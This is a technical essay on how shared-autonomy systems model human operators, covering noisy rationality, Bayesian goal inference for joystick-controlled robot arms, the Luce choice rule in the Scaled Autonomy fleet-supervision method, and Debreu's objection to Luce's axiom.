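# Assumptions of rationality in modelling human choices for shared autonomy, and what happens when they fail

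## Shared autonomy and the usual models of the human operator

In shared autonomy, a human operator and an automated system jointly control a robot or other machine. Engineers use it where full automation is unreliable and full manual control is exhausting, as with robot arms for disabled people, surgical robots, and machines in places too remote or dangerous for a person. To help, the software must estimate what the operator is trying to do. Operators rarely state their goals, so the software infers these from the choices they make, usually by assuming that those choices are fairly good.

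Suppose a person is using a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a cup on a table that also holds a canteen and a block. The software reads the joystick, estimates which object the person wants, and adds some motion of its own. This help matters because a joystick controls far fewer directions of movement than the arm has. On some assistive arms, the operator has to keep pressing a button to switch between moving the hand, lifting it and turning it.

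Suppose an operator supervises a dozen delivery robots. The robots mostly drive themselves, but occasionally one gets stuck, and the operator can control only one at a time. Here the operator and the software share the decision about which robot the operator attends to next. To suggest or choose that robot, the software has to estimate how the operator would rank them.

### Utilities, Q-values and the perfectly rational operator

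The same few terms describe both cases. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the arm and the objects, or the position and condition of every robot in the fleet. An *action* is something the operator can do in that state, such as pushing the joystick left or taking over robot 7. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A *utility function*, written R, measures how much the operator values each action in each state. Robotics papers call it the reward function, and some use its negative, a cost to be minimized.

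The *Q-value*, Q(s,a), is the expected total utility of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It matters because utility at a single moment is a poor guide to action. For example, moving the arm sideways around a jug has a low immediate utility because it brings the arm no closer to the cup, but it has a high Q-value because it lets the arm reach the cup without knocking the jug over.

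A perfectly rational operator always takes the action with the highest Q-value. This model fails almost immediately for a person holding a joystick, because it gives every other action a probability of zero. A single twitch in the wrong direction would permanently rule out the cup as the person's goal.

### Noisy rationality

The usual repair is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. It is the assumption that people choose better options with exponentially higher probability:

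P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ that the operator could have taken. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how sharply choices favour better options. Suppose that three robots need help, and that taking over robot 1 has a Q-value of 2, robot 2 a Q-value of 1, and robot 3 a Q-value of 0. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| β | Robot 1 (Q = 2) | Robot 2 (Q = 1) | Robot 3 (Q = 0) |
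|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

At β = 0 the operator chooses uniformly at random, and at β = 5 the operator is close to a perfect maximiser. In between, mistakes that lose little utility are common and mistakes that lose a lot are rare, which is much of the model's appeal. But β has meaning only relative to the units of utility. Multiplying every Q-value by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a β of 5 in one paper and a β of 1 in another may describe equally careful people.

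Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, call this model "widely used in shared autonomy". Their version replaces the full Q-value with a simpler score for each joystick input, which is how much the input reduces the distance to the object, minus a penalty for the effort of pushing.

### Inferring the goal from the joystick

A model that predicts an operator's actions from their goal can also be used to infer the goal from the actions. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) built a robot arm system on this principle in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, which papers from 2026 still cite. They assumed that the operator has one fixed goal among a known set of objects and pursues it without taking the machine's assistance into account.

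Each object has its own cost function. Every moment spent far from the object adds a fixed cost, and within a set distance that cost falls linearly towards zero. The probability of an input falls exponentially with the total cost it leads to, which is noisy rationality with negative cost in place of reward. The formula has no separate β, so the size of the fixed cost determines how rational the operator is assumed to be.

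Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into an estimate of the goal. The software begins with a prior probability for each object. With each new input it multiplies the current probability of every object by the probability of that input if the object were the goal:

P(goal | inputs) ∝ P(goal) × P(u₁ | x₁, goal) × P(u₂ | x₂, goal) × …

Here u is a joystick input and x is the state in which the operator gave it. Finally, the software rescales the results so that they add up to one. Only the operator's inputs enter the product. If the arm's own motion counted as evidence, assistance towards the cup would raise the cup's probability, which would bring more assistance towards it, without any input from the operator.

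The inferred probability of a goal depends strongly on β. Suppose that two goals, A and B, are equally probable at the start, and that each of five inputs has a Q-value one unit higher if the goal is A than if it is B. If we ignore the normalising sums, which differ somewhat between goals in a real system, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) equal β times the total difference in Q-value. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, with costs in place of Q-values. At β = 1, the five inputs give odds of e⁵, or 148 to 1, in favour of A, which is a probability of 99.3%. At β = 0.2, they give odds of e¹, or 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%.

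A wrong β causes errors even when the goals and utilities are right. Tung and colleagues' simulated system commits to a goal once that goal's probability passes 90%. With that threshold, software that assumes β = 1 would commit to A after three inputs, at a computed probability of 95%. If the operator's real β is 0.2, the correct probability then is 65%, and the software should have waited for eleven inputs.

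### Helping before the goal is certain

Many earlier systems predicted a single goal and blended the machine's motion with the operator's as confidence in that goal grew, but on a cluttered table this confidence comes late. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) tested a blending method on a feeding task in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. The method assisted only 31% of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to first become confident enough to help.

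The 2015 system helps from the start. Its designers treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the state (here the operator's goal) is hidden. Solving this exactly is infeasible for a moving arm, so they used an approximation called hindsight optimisation, in which the software picks its action as if the goal would be revealed at the next step. For each possible action, the software then only has to average the remaining cost over all the goals, weighting each goal by its probability.

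Suppose the probability that the operator wants the cup is 60%, and the block 40%. Moving forward leaves a remaining cost of 5 for either object. Veering left leaves 4 if the goal is the cup and 8 if it is the block, and veering right leaves 8 and 4. The average costs are 5 for forward, 5.6 for left and 6.4 for right, so the arm moves forward, which helps with either object. Once the cup's probability passes 75%, left has the lowest average cost. If the hand is already midway between two equally probable objects, no movement helps with both, and the arm adds little until the operator's next push makes one object more probable.

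The shortcut has a known defect: because it assumes the goal will soon be known, the system never acts to find it out. The designers accepted this because the operator keeps supplying inputs anyway and people find it irritating when a machine queries them.

They compared the method with blending in a study of ten people, all with experience in robotics, who each grasped the canteen, the block and the cup once with each system. Participants were faster with hindsight optimisation (p = 0.006) and used less joystick input (p = 0.021). Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), though with so few people this leaning towards blending was not statistically significant. They did feel more in control with blending, and one complained that the new system seemed to have a mind of its own. Some who disliked it spent their trials pushing against the arm,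 which suggests that the cost function did not describe how they wanted to reach the object. The speed advantage may overstate the benefit of hindsight optimisation, because the blending method measured its confidence by the distance to the nearest object and so gave no help from far away.

In the later feeding study, 23 able-bodied participants had a harder task, lining up a fork above one of three bites of food. They succeeded more often with hindsight optimisation than with unassisted control or blending, though the difference from blending only just reached significance (p = 0.0498). This time they also preferred hindsight optimisation. The researchers had expected people to accept less control when a task is hard, and the results of the two studies fit that, although the tasks, robots and participants differed.

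### The same inference in 2026

Much of the 2015 design is now dated because its designers had to list the goals in advance and write the costs by hand. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a large language model uses a description of the scene to propose goals as the work goes on, such as opening the oven and then putting food in it. The model also writes the code for the arm's assistance.

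The method for inferring the operator's goal from joystick input has hardly changed. The software multiplies the weight of each goal by a likelihood proportional to exp[β(similarity + 1)], where similarity measures how closely the operator's push lines up with the motion the arm's own code would produce for that goal. Fu and colleagues call the update "functionally identical" to the one in earlier work, including work by Javdani's group. But the score inside the exponential measures agreement in direction, whereas a Q-value measures how much the push is worth to the operator, so a push that barely matters can count as much as a decisive one.

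The designers also added safeguards in case their model was wrong. No goal's weight may exceed 95%. If the operator's input points away from the motion for every proposed goal, the arm stops assisting. Even above the 80% threshold for assistance, the machine's motion makes up only a tenth of the blend, so the operator can always override it. In a study with 12 people, success rates and completion times were about the same as with manual control. Participants spent less of that time using the joystick, and 11 of the 12 liked this system best.

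Software can infer an operator's goal without a utility function. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, also apply Bayes' rule, but to joystick direction and eye gaze, with bell-curve likelihoods. Their software reached 90% confidence in a target after 2.6 seconds on average. It still relies on people steering and looking towards the thing they want, though this is a weaker assumption about the operator than utility-based models require.

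### Why engineers assume rationality

The main reason to assume that operators are rational is that it helps engineers predict what they will do in new situations. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, note that an engineer needs only the utilities of the outcomes and ordinary optimisation tools to make such a prediction for a rational agent. If a few minutes of joystick data show that an operator wants the cup and avoids the jug, the software can predict what the operator will do when someone moves the jug. A table of what people did in old situations doesn't allow this. Ho and Griffiths also say plainly that the assumption is false, and that since the 1970s psychologists have been documenting how people depart from it.

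A structured model of the human operator can save data even when it is false. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) measured the saving in a driving simulator, where a robot car had to merge in front of a simulated human driver. One version of the car assumed that the driver was maximising a utility and learned the utility's weights. Another fitted a neural network to the driver's behaviour. Both started with recordings of the driver alone on the road. The utility model implied that a driver who dislikes collisions will brake for a merging car, so the car using it merged. The network's training data contained no such reaction, so its car hung back and let the driver pass, and more data of the same sort did not change this. The network caught up only after the experimenters gave it examples of ideal merges, and it needed about ten times as much data.

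The utility model also performed well when the experimenters changed the simulated driver to violate the model's assumptions, but this was partly luck. The model wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver would yield. This led a planner that looked only a few steps ahead to merge, which happened to work out well in this scenario. The study used only simulated drivers.

A more modest version of the argument is probably the one to keep. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, assume only that people act closer to the optimum than to random chance. They start from optimal behaviour and use the scarce human data to learn how people depart from it. Some such starting point seems hard to do without when data are scarce. Ho and Griffiths describe a contest to predict choices between gambles, in which psychologists' and economists' models tended to beat off-the-shelf machine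 learning when there were 90 pairs of gambles to learn from. A neural network with no theory built in later outperformed the psychological theories on a data set of over 10,000 pairs, but no one has that many recordings of one operator rescuing one fleet.

### Knowing, picking and executing

"The operator is rational" runs together three claims that can fail separately.

The usual models assume that the operator knows how good each option is, so their rating of it matches its real Q-value. A driver who doesn't see a car in their blind spot violates this assumption, though they may still choose well given what they can see.

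One assumption is that operators choose the option they rate highest. An operator who knows that robot 9 matters most, but chooses robot 4 because it is at the top of the screen, violates this assumption.

The usual models assume that the operator's hand and the joystick deliver what the operator decided. Tung and colleagues simulate a failure of this assumption alone. Their simulated operator always knows the right object and aims straight at it, but random noise disturbs the command. This noise can be enough to make the software infer the wrong goal. With eight objects in random positions, the software identified the right one in 25% of picks. Rearranging the objects to keep the goals distinguishable raised this to 54%.

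Engineers can easily mistake a gap in their model for a failure of one of these assumptions. One of the drivers simulated by Swamy and colleagues dislikes having another car in the blind spot and speeds up or slows down to avoid it. Software whose utility function omits that dislike would rate this as bad driving, even though the driver has made no mistake.

Noisy rationality relaxes only two of the three claims. The formula uses the real Q-value, so the model still assumes that the operator knows the value of each action, and β alone has to account for every error in picking and executing one. The model also treats these errors as independent of one another. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that because of this assumption, such models fail when people's departures from the optimum are consistent over time, though they predict well when people are close to optimal.

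Suppose the fleet's log records that the operator took control of robot 4 while robot 9 stood blocked. The operator may have believed that robot 4 was stuck when it was only waiting for a door. They may have known it was not stuck but chosen the nearest icon anyway, or they may have clicked the wrong icon. Software with a single β can respond to any of these errors only by lowering β, which gives every later choice a little less weight. That response is about right for a misclick. But an operator who mistakes waiting robots for stuck ones will make the same mistake at the next door, and a lower β does not help predict it.

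## How an assisted-choice system learns which robot the operator would control

An operator who knows which kinds of trouble deserve attention may still miss them when there are too many robots to watch. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) proposed a system for this situation. The operator first supervises four robots, few enough to watch them all, while software records which one they choose to control. The software then makes that choice in a fleet of twelve, and the operator drives the chosen robot.

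Swamy and colleagues presented the system at a robotics conference in 2020, and its ratio of twelve robots to one person is no longer ambitious. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, or one for every 43, although they advise the cars and do not drive them. The 2020 system is still worth studying in detail because its designers wrote down most of their assumptions about the operator, several of them as formulas.

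### From driving one robot to supervising twelve

The operator first drives a single robot while the software records each state and the operator's action in it. The robot's own policy is then to repeat the operator's action from the recorded state most similar to its current one. Better methods of imitation existed in 2019, but the designers chose a crude one because they wanted robots that sometimes fail, as real robots do even with the best available policies.

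Next, the operator supervises four robots, steering one while the other three drive themselves with the copied policy. The operator can switch robots at any time. At every timestep, the software records the states of all four robots and which one the operator is controlling. The designers use these records to train a *scoring model*, φ̂, a small neural network that estimates the operator's *scoring function*, φ. The scoring function is the operator's internal rating of how useful it would be to take control of a robot in a given state.

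With twelve robots, the software computes φ̂ for each and switches the operator to the robot with the highest score. Swamy and colleagues call this assisted choice. The operator's driving also produces new recordings, which the designers add to the old ones before retraining the robots' policy. They expected the robots to learn more from recordings made in difficult places than from those made in easy ones.

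### Fitting the scoring model to the choices

The designers assume that the operator takes control of robot i with probability

P(i) = exp(φ(sᵢ)) / Σ exp(φ(sⱼ))

where sᵢ is the state of robot i and the sum runs over all the robots in the fleet. This is the *Luce choice rule*, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, and it has the same form as noisy rationality. It needs no separate β because the spread of the scores does the same job.

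Unlike the Q-value in noisy rationality, φ is the operator's own rating, which may be wrong. An operator who mistakes waiting robots for stuck ones can still satisfy the Luce rule perfectly, with a φ that is too high for waiting robots.

To estimate φ, the software looks for the network weights θ that make the recorded choices most probable. This amounts to minimising the loss

ℓ(θ) = Σ [ −φ_θ(s_chosen) + log Σ exp(φ_θ(sⱼ)) ]

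The outer sum runs over the recorded timesteps, and the inner sum runs over the robots in the fleet at each timestep. Each term in square brackets is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the operator's actual choice, so a low probability adds a lot to the loss.

Suppose the half-trained network scores four robots at 2, 1, 0 and 0. The Luce rule turns these scores into probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. If the operator was controlling robot 1, the loss for that timestep is 0.49. If they were controlling robot 2, the loss is 1.49. In that second case, training pushes robot 2's score up with a strength of 0.78, which is one minus its probability. It pushes every other score down with a strength equal to that robot's probability, so robot 1, which the network wrongly ranked first, is pushed down by 0.61, and robots 3 and 4 by only 0.08 each.

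Adding the same number to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the choices reveal only differences between scores, and φ̂ has no meaningful zero. The software can rank twelve robots but cannot conclude that none of them needs help, so it always sends the operator to one of them. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) instead train a robot to request help only when it is likely to be useful, in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*.

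Besides saving the operator's attention, automatic switching can in principle follow the operator's ratings more faithfully than the operator does. Even in a fleet of four, an operator whose scores for the robots are 2, 1, 0 and 0 chooses the highest-rated one 61% of the time, while software that has learned those scores chooses it every time. This removes slips in choosing, but not mistakes in the ratings themselves.

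### Why copy the operator at all?

A model that predicts choices well is only worth obeying if the choices are good. Swamy and colleagues therefore add an assumption about where φ comes from:

φ = arg max E[ Σᵢ Σₜ R(sᵢᵗ, aᵢᵗ) | π_H, π_R ]

Here R is the operator's utility function, π_H is the operator's way of driving and π_R is the robots' policy. The sums run over every robot i and every timestep t. Of all the scoring functions the operator could have used, φ is the one that leads to the highest expected total utility across the fleet when the operator drives the chosen robot and the rest drive themselves.

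Under this assumption, a high score means that the operator's time would be more useful on this robot than on the others, not that this robot is in the worst trouble. For example, an optimal φ would give a low score to a robot that has lost a wheel, because an operator with a joystick can't do anything for it.

The loss does not use this formula. The software has no access to R, and it would fit a careless operator's choices the same way as a careful one's. The formula matters only for the claim that copying the choices will improve the fleet's performance. If the formula is false, φ̂ could predict every choice correctly and the fleet could still do badly.

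The formula is also consistent with the Luce rule only if something limits how large the operator's scores can get. Otherwise, the operator could usually raise the fleet's total by doubling all their scores, since this would make slips rarer, and then raise it further by doubling them again.

### The assumptions, one by one

Swamy and colleagues' argument needs six separate assumptions:

- **Noisy choice.** The operator prefers higher-scoring robots with exponentially higher probability, and the slips are independent.
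- **Independent scores.** A robot's score depends on its own state and not on what the other robots are doing.
- **Optimal control.** Once the operator has taken over a robot, they drive it in the way that maximises R.
- **Optimal scoring.** The operator's φ maximises the total utility of the fleet.
- **Full attention with few robots.** When there are four robots, the operator has rated all four before choosing.
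- **An unchanged φ with many robots.** With twelve robots the operator would still rate each one as before, if only they had time to look.

The assumptions of full attention and an unchanged φ justify going from four robots to twelve. Swamy and colleagues accept that an operator facing a large fleet will make systematically suboptimal choices, meaning errors that recur in a pattern, because nobody can keep rating twelve robots at once. They attribute these errors to limited attention alone, and assume that the operator's judgement is intact and that the records from the small fleet capture it.

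Even four robots may be too many for one operator to follow closely. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) call Scaled Autonomy the closest earlier work to their own, but object that one person can find even a small fleet hard to monitor and control. In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008) had people control simulated search-and-rescue robots. Performance improved between four robots and eight and got worse between eight and twelve, so twelve is a reasonable choice for a fleet that is too large. But performance per robot fell as the team grew, and workload rose throughout. Operators with four robots probably have some attention to spare, but this is a weaker claim than that they have rated every robot at every timestep.

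Swamy and colleagues openly simplify by scoring each robot independently, because a model in which every robot's score depended on every other robot would be impractical for large fleets. The operator's choice still depends on the whole fleet, since the operator may pass over a robot with a score of 2 for one with a score of 3. But under this assumption, adding a third robot cannot change how the first two rank against each other.

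The best order for two tasks can change when a third is added. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves this for AI agents that are waiting for answers from the same person, where an agent may also find its answer by searching old records. In the paper's example, task A has a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance of being settled by a search. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance of being settled by a search. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 against 6.135. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can settle it. With C added, the expected total cost is 7.650 if the person answers A first and 7.360 if they answer B first, because a search will probably settle A in the meantime and leave the person free for C. A and B are the same as before, so no fixed score for each task gives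 the right order in both cases.

In a delivery fleet, a robot that often frees itself could correspond to task A. The loss may be tolerable, though. In this example, someone who always put A ahead of B would do about 4% worse than necessary when C was present and no worse when it was absent. Wang and colleagues also say that approximate scores can still be useful. Independence is probably one of the safer assumptions on the list for a system that has to score twelve robots many times a minute.

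### A simulated operator

Swamy and colleagues first tested the method with a program in place of the human operator, so that they could check the software's estimate of φ against the true one. The program had learned to play by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The robots moved through a level built in the video game *Doom*, with three linked rooms containing hazards, health packs and a goal. Each robot's state consisted of four numbers, giving its two position coordinates, heading and health.

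The researchers gave this artificial operator the scoring function

φ(s) = V^{π_H}(s) − V^{π_R}(s)

where V is the expected total reward from state s onwards. The score is thus the gain in value from having the operator drive the robot instead of leaving it to its own policy. The software learned from the program's choices among four robots and then had to choose among twelve.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second scoring model as an ordinary classifier, using the same kind of data. It took one robot's state at a time as input and learned to distinguish states in which the operator had intervened from states in which they had not. It therefore treated each state as having some absolute need for help.

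The model based on the Luce rule picked the same top robot as the true φ 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the classifier and about 8% for random guessing among twelve robots. The fleet's total reward was only slightly lower with the Luce model than with the true φ, so many of the remaining disagreements presumably concerned robots with similar scores. Robots retrained on the new recordings did best when the true φ had allocated the operator's time, next best with the Luce model and worst with the classifier.

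The classifier does badly because it treats an operator leaving a robot alone as evidence that the robot didn't need help. The operator can control only one robot, so a neglected robot may have badly needed help while another needed it more. Suppose, with made-up numbers for the delivery fleet, that some robot is stuck at a kerb in each of a hundred recorded moments. In eighty of them, another robot is trapped in a crowd, and the operator helps the trapped robot 72 times and the one at the kerb 8 times. In the other twenty, the remaining three robots are on clear pavement, and the operator helps the one at the kerb 16 times, which brings its total to 24. In a different hundred moments, one robot is at an ordinary crossing and the other three are on clear pavement. The operator takes the one at the crossing 30 times, which is more often than the robot at the kerb was helped but hardly more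 than the 25 expected by chance.

The classifier counts 24 interventions in a hundred at the kerb and 30 in a hundred at the crossing, so it ranks the crossing higher. The Luce model accounts for the alternatives. From the twenty moments without a crowd, it puts the kerb 2.5 points above clear pavement, while the crossing is only 0.25 above. It treats the 72 times the kerb lost to the crowd as evidence that crowds are worse than kerbs, not that kerbs are harmless. The rate of intervention in a given state depends on what else is happening in the fleet. Because the classifier ignores this, its errors would get worse in a fleet of a different size or with a different mix of problems.

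### The simulated ratings were not optimal either

Swamy and colleagues call the artificial operator's φ a heuristic and acknowledge that it need not satisfy the optimal-scoring assumption. The formula compares the operator driving a robot for the rest of the episode with the operator never driving it, but an operator with a fleet does neither.

Suppose one robot faces a long, slightly awkward route. The operator would gain 10 units of reward by driving it, spread evenly over the next hundred timesteps. A second robot is stuck at a kerb, and a short burst of driving would gain 6 units, after which it could continue alone. The simulated φ is 10 for the first robot and 6 for the second. But if the operator stays with a robot for only fifteen timesteps, they gain 1.5 units from the first and all 6 from the second.

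In a simulation of delivery robots, *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) found that a related rule performed worse than one based on the *Whittle index*. The related rule sent operators to the robots that would benefit most from operator control at that moment, as measured by the difference between two Q-values. A robot's Whittle index is the hypothetical penalty per timestep of operator time at which help would just stop being worthwhile, and operators go to the robots with the highest index. In fleets small enough to compute the optimum, the cost under the Whittle index rule was at most 1.13 times the optimal cost.

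The benefit rule still came second, ahead of looking one or two steps into the future and well ahead of sending operators to a random stuck robot. An operator who rates robots by how much the operator's help would benefit each one is therefore probably not far wrong. The Whittle index also has the drawback of requiring a cost function to minimise and the chances that each robot will fail or recover, with and without an operator. Scaled Autonomy does not need these inputs because it relies on the operator to have judged them already.

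The simulation showed that the software can learn a scoring function from choices in a small fleet and apply it in a larger one. But the assumptions most likely to fail with people were built into the simulation, because the operator was a program that could process all four robots and whose ratings did not change when there were twelve.

### The study with twelve people

The researchers then repeated the procedure with twelve human participants (average age 21). Each trained a robot over ten episodes, using the arrow keys to correct it whenever it did something they disliked. They then managed four robots, choosing freely among them, and finally twelve. They played the twelve-robot stage under two conditions, in an order that varied between participants. With manual choice, they could see every robot and picked one themselves. With assisted choice, the software switched them to the robot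 with the highest score every fifteen timesteps.

The fleets earned significantly more reward with assisted choice, F(1,184) = 12.96, p < 0.001. The 184 is roughly the number of independent observations the test assumes. The study had only twelve participants, so the analysis must have counted each person's repeated trials separately. Trials by the same person resemble one another, so the evidence is probably a little weaker than the p-value indicates.

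Some of the improvement may have come not from φ̂ but from other effects of assisted choice, which also freed participants from scanning twelve views and made them move on at regular intervals. The study had no condition in which the software switched people by a simple rule or at random, so it cannot separate these effects from the benefit of the learned ranking. The simulation did compare two scoring models under otherwise equal conditions, but it had no human operators and so could not test the effect of relieving their attention.

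The recordings that participants made with assisted choice did not produce significantly better robots, F(1,23) = 0.31, p = 0.59. Swamy and colleagues suggest that switching every fifteen timesteps was too slow to collect enough informative driving. The benefit could also be small, and a study of this size can't distinguish between these explanations.

Participants rated two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), once before and once after the researchers told them their fleets' scores:

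| Statement | Manual choice | Assisted choice | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was easy to guide the robots (before) | 2.92 | 4.50 | < 0.01 |
| I was successful at guiding the robots (before) | 2.25 | 3.92 | < 0.01 |
| It was easy to guide the robots (after) | 2.67 | 4.17 | < 0.01 |
| I was successful at guiding the robots (after) | 2.92 | 3.25 | 0.37 |

People found assisted choice easier than manual choice, both before and after they learned their scores. They also felt more successful with assistance at first, but after seeing the scores they rated their manual work higher and their assisted work lower, and most of the difference disappeared. Even the best average rating, 4.50, was only slightly better than neutral, so managing twelve of these robots was evidently unpleasant with or without help.

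The learned scoring models differed from person to person. One predicted that its participant would take over robots near the goal, where the robots that participant had trained tended to fail. Another predicted takeovers around health packs, where its participant's robots manoeuvred badly. This is encouraging because it suggests that people take over where help is needed. It also means that φ̂ partly reflects the weaknesses of one robot policy. If retraining fixed the failures near the goal, the old model would keep sending the operator there until someone recorded new choices.

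Before settling on automatic switching, Swamy and colleagues piloted an interface that still showed all the robots but highlighted the one with the highest score, leaving the decision to the operator. Participants tended to find this confusing and preferred the automatic switch. With a highlight, an operator who is already short of attention has to judge the suggestion as well as the robots. But the researchers describe the pilot in only one footnote, without figures, and better-designed suggestions might have fared differently.

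### Three robots on a real floor

A final demonstration used small wheeled robots called JetBots, which drove laps around a course while avoiding buckets and other obstacles. One of the paper's authors was the only operator, and first recorded 2,000 examples of driving, then 1,300 choices between two robots. The software used these choices to allocate the operator among three robots, switching every five seconds. Each completed lap earned one point.

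Over five one-minute trials, the fleet scored better with assisted choice than with manual choice. The operator had tended to intervene when robots were close to the bucket, close to the boundary or in a corner where they often got stuck, and the scoring model gave high scores to robots in those places. The trials showed that the method can run on physical machines with position data from a motion-capture system. They provide little evidence about limited attention, because most people can watch three slow robots, and none about operators who don't know how the software works.

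### The ceiling set by the operator's own ratings

Swamy and colleagues warned that, outside the laboratory, learning φ for a complex task could be as hard as learning to drive like the operator, in which case one might as well automate the driving. They also thought that people might change both their driving and their scoring as the fleet grows. An operator with four delivery robots has time to guide one carefully along a difficult street, but with twelve might decide to free each robot quickly and move on. The choices recorded with four robots would then reflect a strategy the operator no longer uses. Swamy and colleagues suggested repeating the recording and fitting as the fleet grows, but left this for later work.

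They treat optimal scoring differently from the other assumptions, saying they adopted it for clarity and could do without it. If the operator's φ is suboptimal, they write, the method is still useful but will "at best, match the performance of the user's suboptimal" φ. Doing better would require evidence besides the choices, such as a record of which interventions helped. Without it, an operator who rushes to every robot waiting at a door will teach the software to send them to such robots. Because the software monitors every robot, in a fleet of twelve it will send the operator to some they would otherwise have missed.

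## The Luce choice rule and the choices it gets wrong

Scaled Autonomy uses the Luce rule to turn an operator's choices into scores. If people don't choose as the rule describes, the scores can be wrong even when the operator's judgement is sound. The rule follows from one assumption, which Luce published in 1959. Within a year, the economist Gérard Debreu produced a counterexample.

### From Luce's axiom to the exponential formula

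Luce's *choice axiom* is the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. Suppose an operator is three times as likely to choose robot 1 as robot 2 when only those two need help. Under the axiom, both probabilities may fall when twelve robots need help, but the operator is still three times as likely to choose robot 1 as robot 2.

To derive the formula, take any robot as a reference, call it robot 0, and define the strength v of every robot as the odds of choosing it over robot 0:

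v(i) = P(i) / P(0)

By the axiom, v(i) is the same in every fleet. Dividing v(i) by v(j) cancels P(0) and leaves the odds between robots i and j, which the axiom also keeps the same when robot 0 is absent. The probabilities are therefore proportional to the strengths, and because they add up to one,

P(i) = v(i) / Σ v(j)

If the operator has some chance of choosing each robot, every strength is positive and so has a logarithm. Setting φ(i) = ln v(i) gives the exponential formula.

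The exponential only changes the notation as long as φ can be whatever number fits the choices. It becomes a real assumption in noisy rationality, which replaces φ with βQ. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) separates Luce's axiom, which makes choice probability a ratio of strengths, from the added assumption that strength is exponential in reward.

We can infer only the differences between scores from choices, because the reference robot is arbitrary and picking a different one would add the same constant to every score.

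The axiom is itself a kind of rationality assumption. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) proved that it is a probabilistic version of the weak axiom of revealed preference, a consistency condition that economists apply to perfectly rational choosers. Roughly, someone who chooses A over B from one set of options should not choose B over A from another. An operator's choices can be noisy and still satisfy Luce's axiom, but not if the noise depends on which robots are in the fleet.

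### Scores with noise added

The same formula follows from a story about what happens inside the operator's head. The operator rates each robot at φ(i) + ε(i), where ε(i) is random noise, and takes the robot with the highest total. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, calls this a random utility model. It gives the Luce rule if the noise is independent for each robot and follows the *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail:

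P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x))

*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a short proof in which each robot i has an alarm that goes off at a random moment, at an average rate of v(i). The chance that robot i's alarm goes off first is v(i) divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Luce rule. A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of this kind of random waiting time, so the robot with the highest noisy rating is the one whose alarm goes off first.

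Yellott also proved that no other distribution of independent noise gives the Luce rule when there are three or more options. With only two options, normally distributed noise gives almost the same probabilities as the Luce rule.

### What automatic selection gains, and what it can lose

Suppose one robot scores 2 and the rest score 0. In a fleet of four, the operator picks the top robot with probability e² / (e² + 3), or 71%. In a fleet of twelve, this falls to e² / (e² + 11), or 40%, even though the operator has looked at every robot. Each of the eleven others has a chance of a large noise value, and together they are as likely to be chosen as a single robot with a score of ln 11, or 2.4. Worse choices in a bigger fleet therefore do not by themselves show that the operator's attention has run out.

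Software that always takes the highest score removes this noise. Whether that helps depends on the source of the noise, which in a random utility model can be error or something real that the observer didn't measure. An operator who passes over the highest-scoring robot may have made a mistake, or may have seen a child climbing on another robot. McFadden notes that a person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different utilities.

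| Fleet | Chance that the operator picks the top robot | Average gain from automatic selection if the noise is all error | Average loss if the noise is all real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 robots | 71% | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 12 robots | 40% | 1.20 | 0.91 |

Gains and losses are in points of score per choice. If the noise is error, the operator with twelve robots averages 0.40 × 2 = 0.80 points and the software gets 2. If the noise is real utility, the operator was right every time, and the software's average loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the operator picks the top robot. Between these two cases, automatic selection among the twelve robots does harm once each point of noise represents more than about 0.57 points of real utility.

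We can't tell from the choices alone which case holds, because both give the same probabilities, but we can tell from the results. The fleets in the study by Swamy and colleagues earned more with assisted choice, so error probably outweighed information there. But the study used a video game, which left little for a participant to notice that the software had missed, and there is much more to notice on a pavement.

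### Duplicates

Debreu's objection is now usually illustrated with buses. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* describes a commuter who can go by car or by bus, where both take equally long and only travel time matters. The commuter takes each half the time. The bus company then paints half of its red buses blue. The Luce rule treats the car, the red bus and the blue bus as three equal options and gives each a third, so the repainting raises the predicted share of bus travel from 50% to 67%. A sensible prediction is 50% for the car and 25% for each colour of bus.

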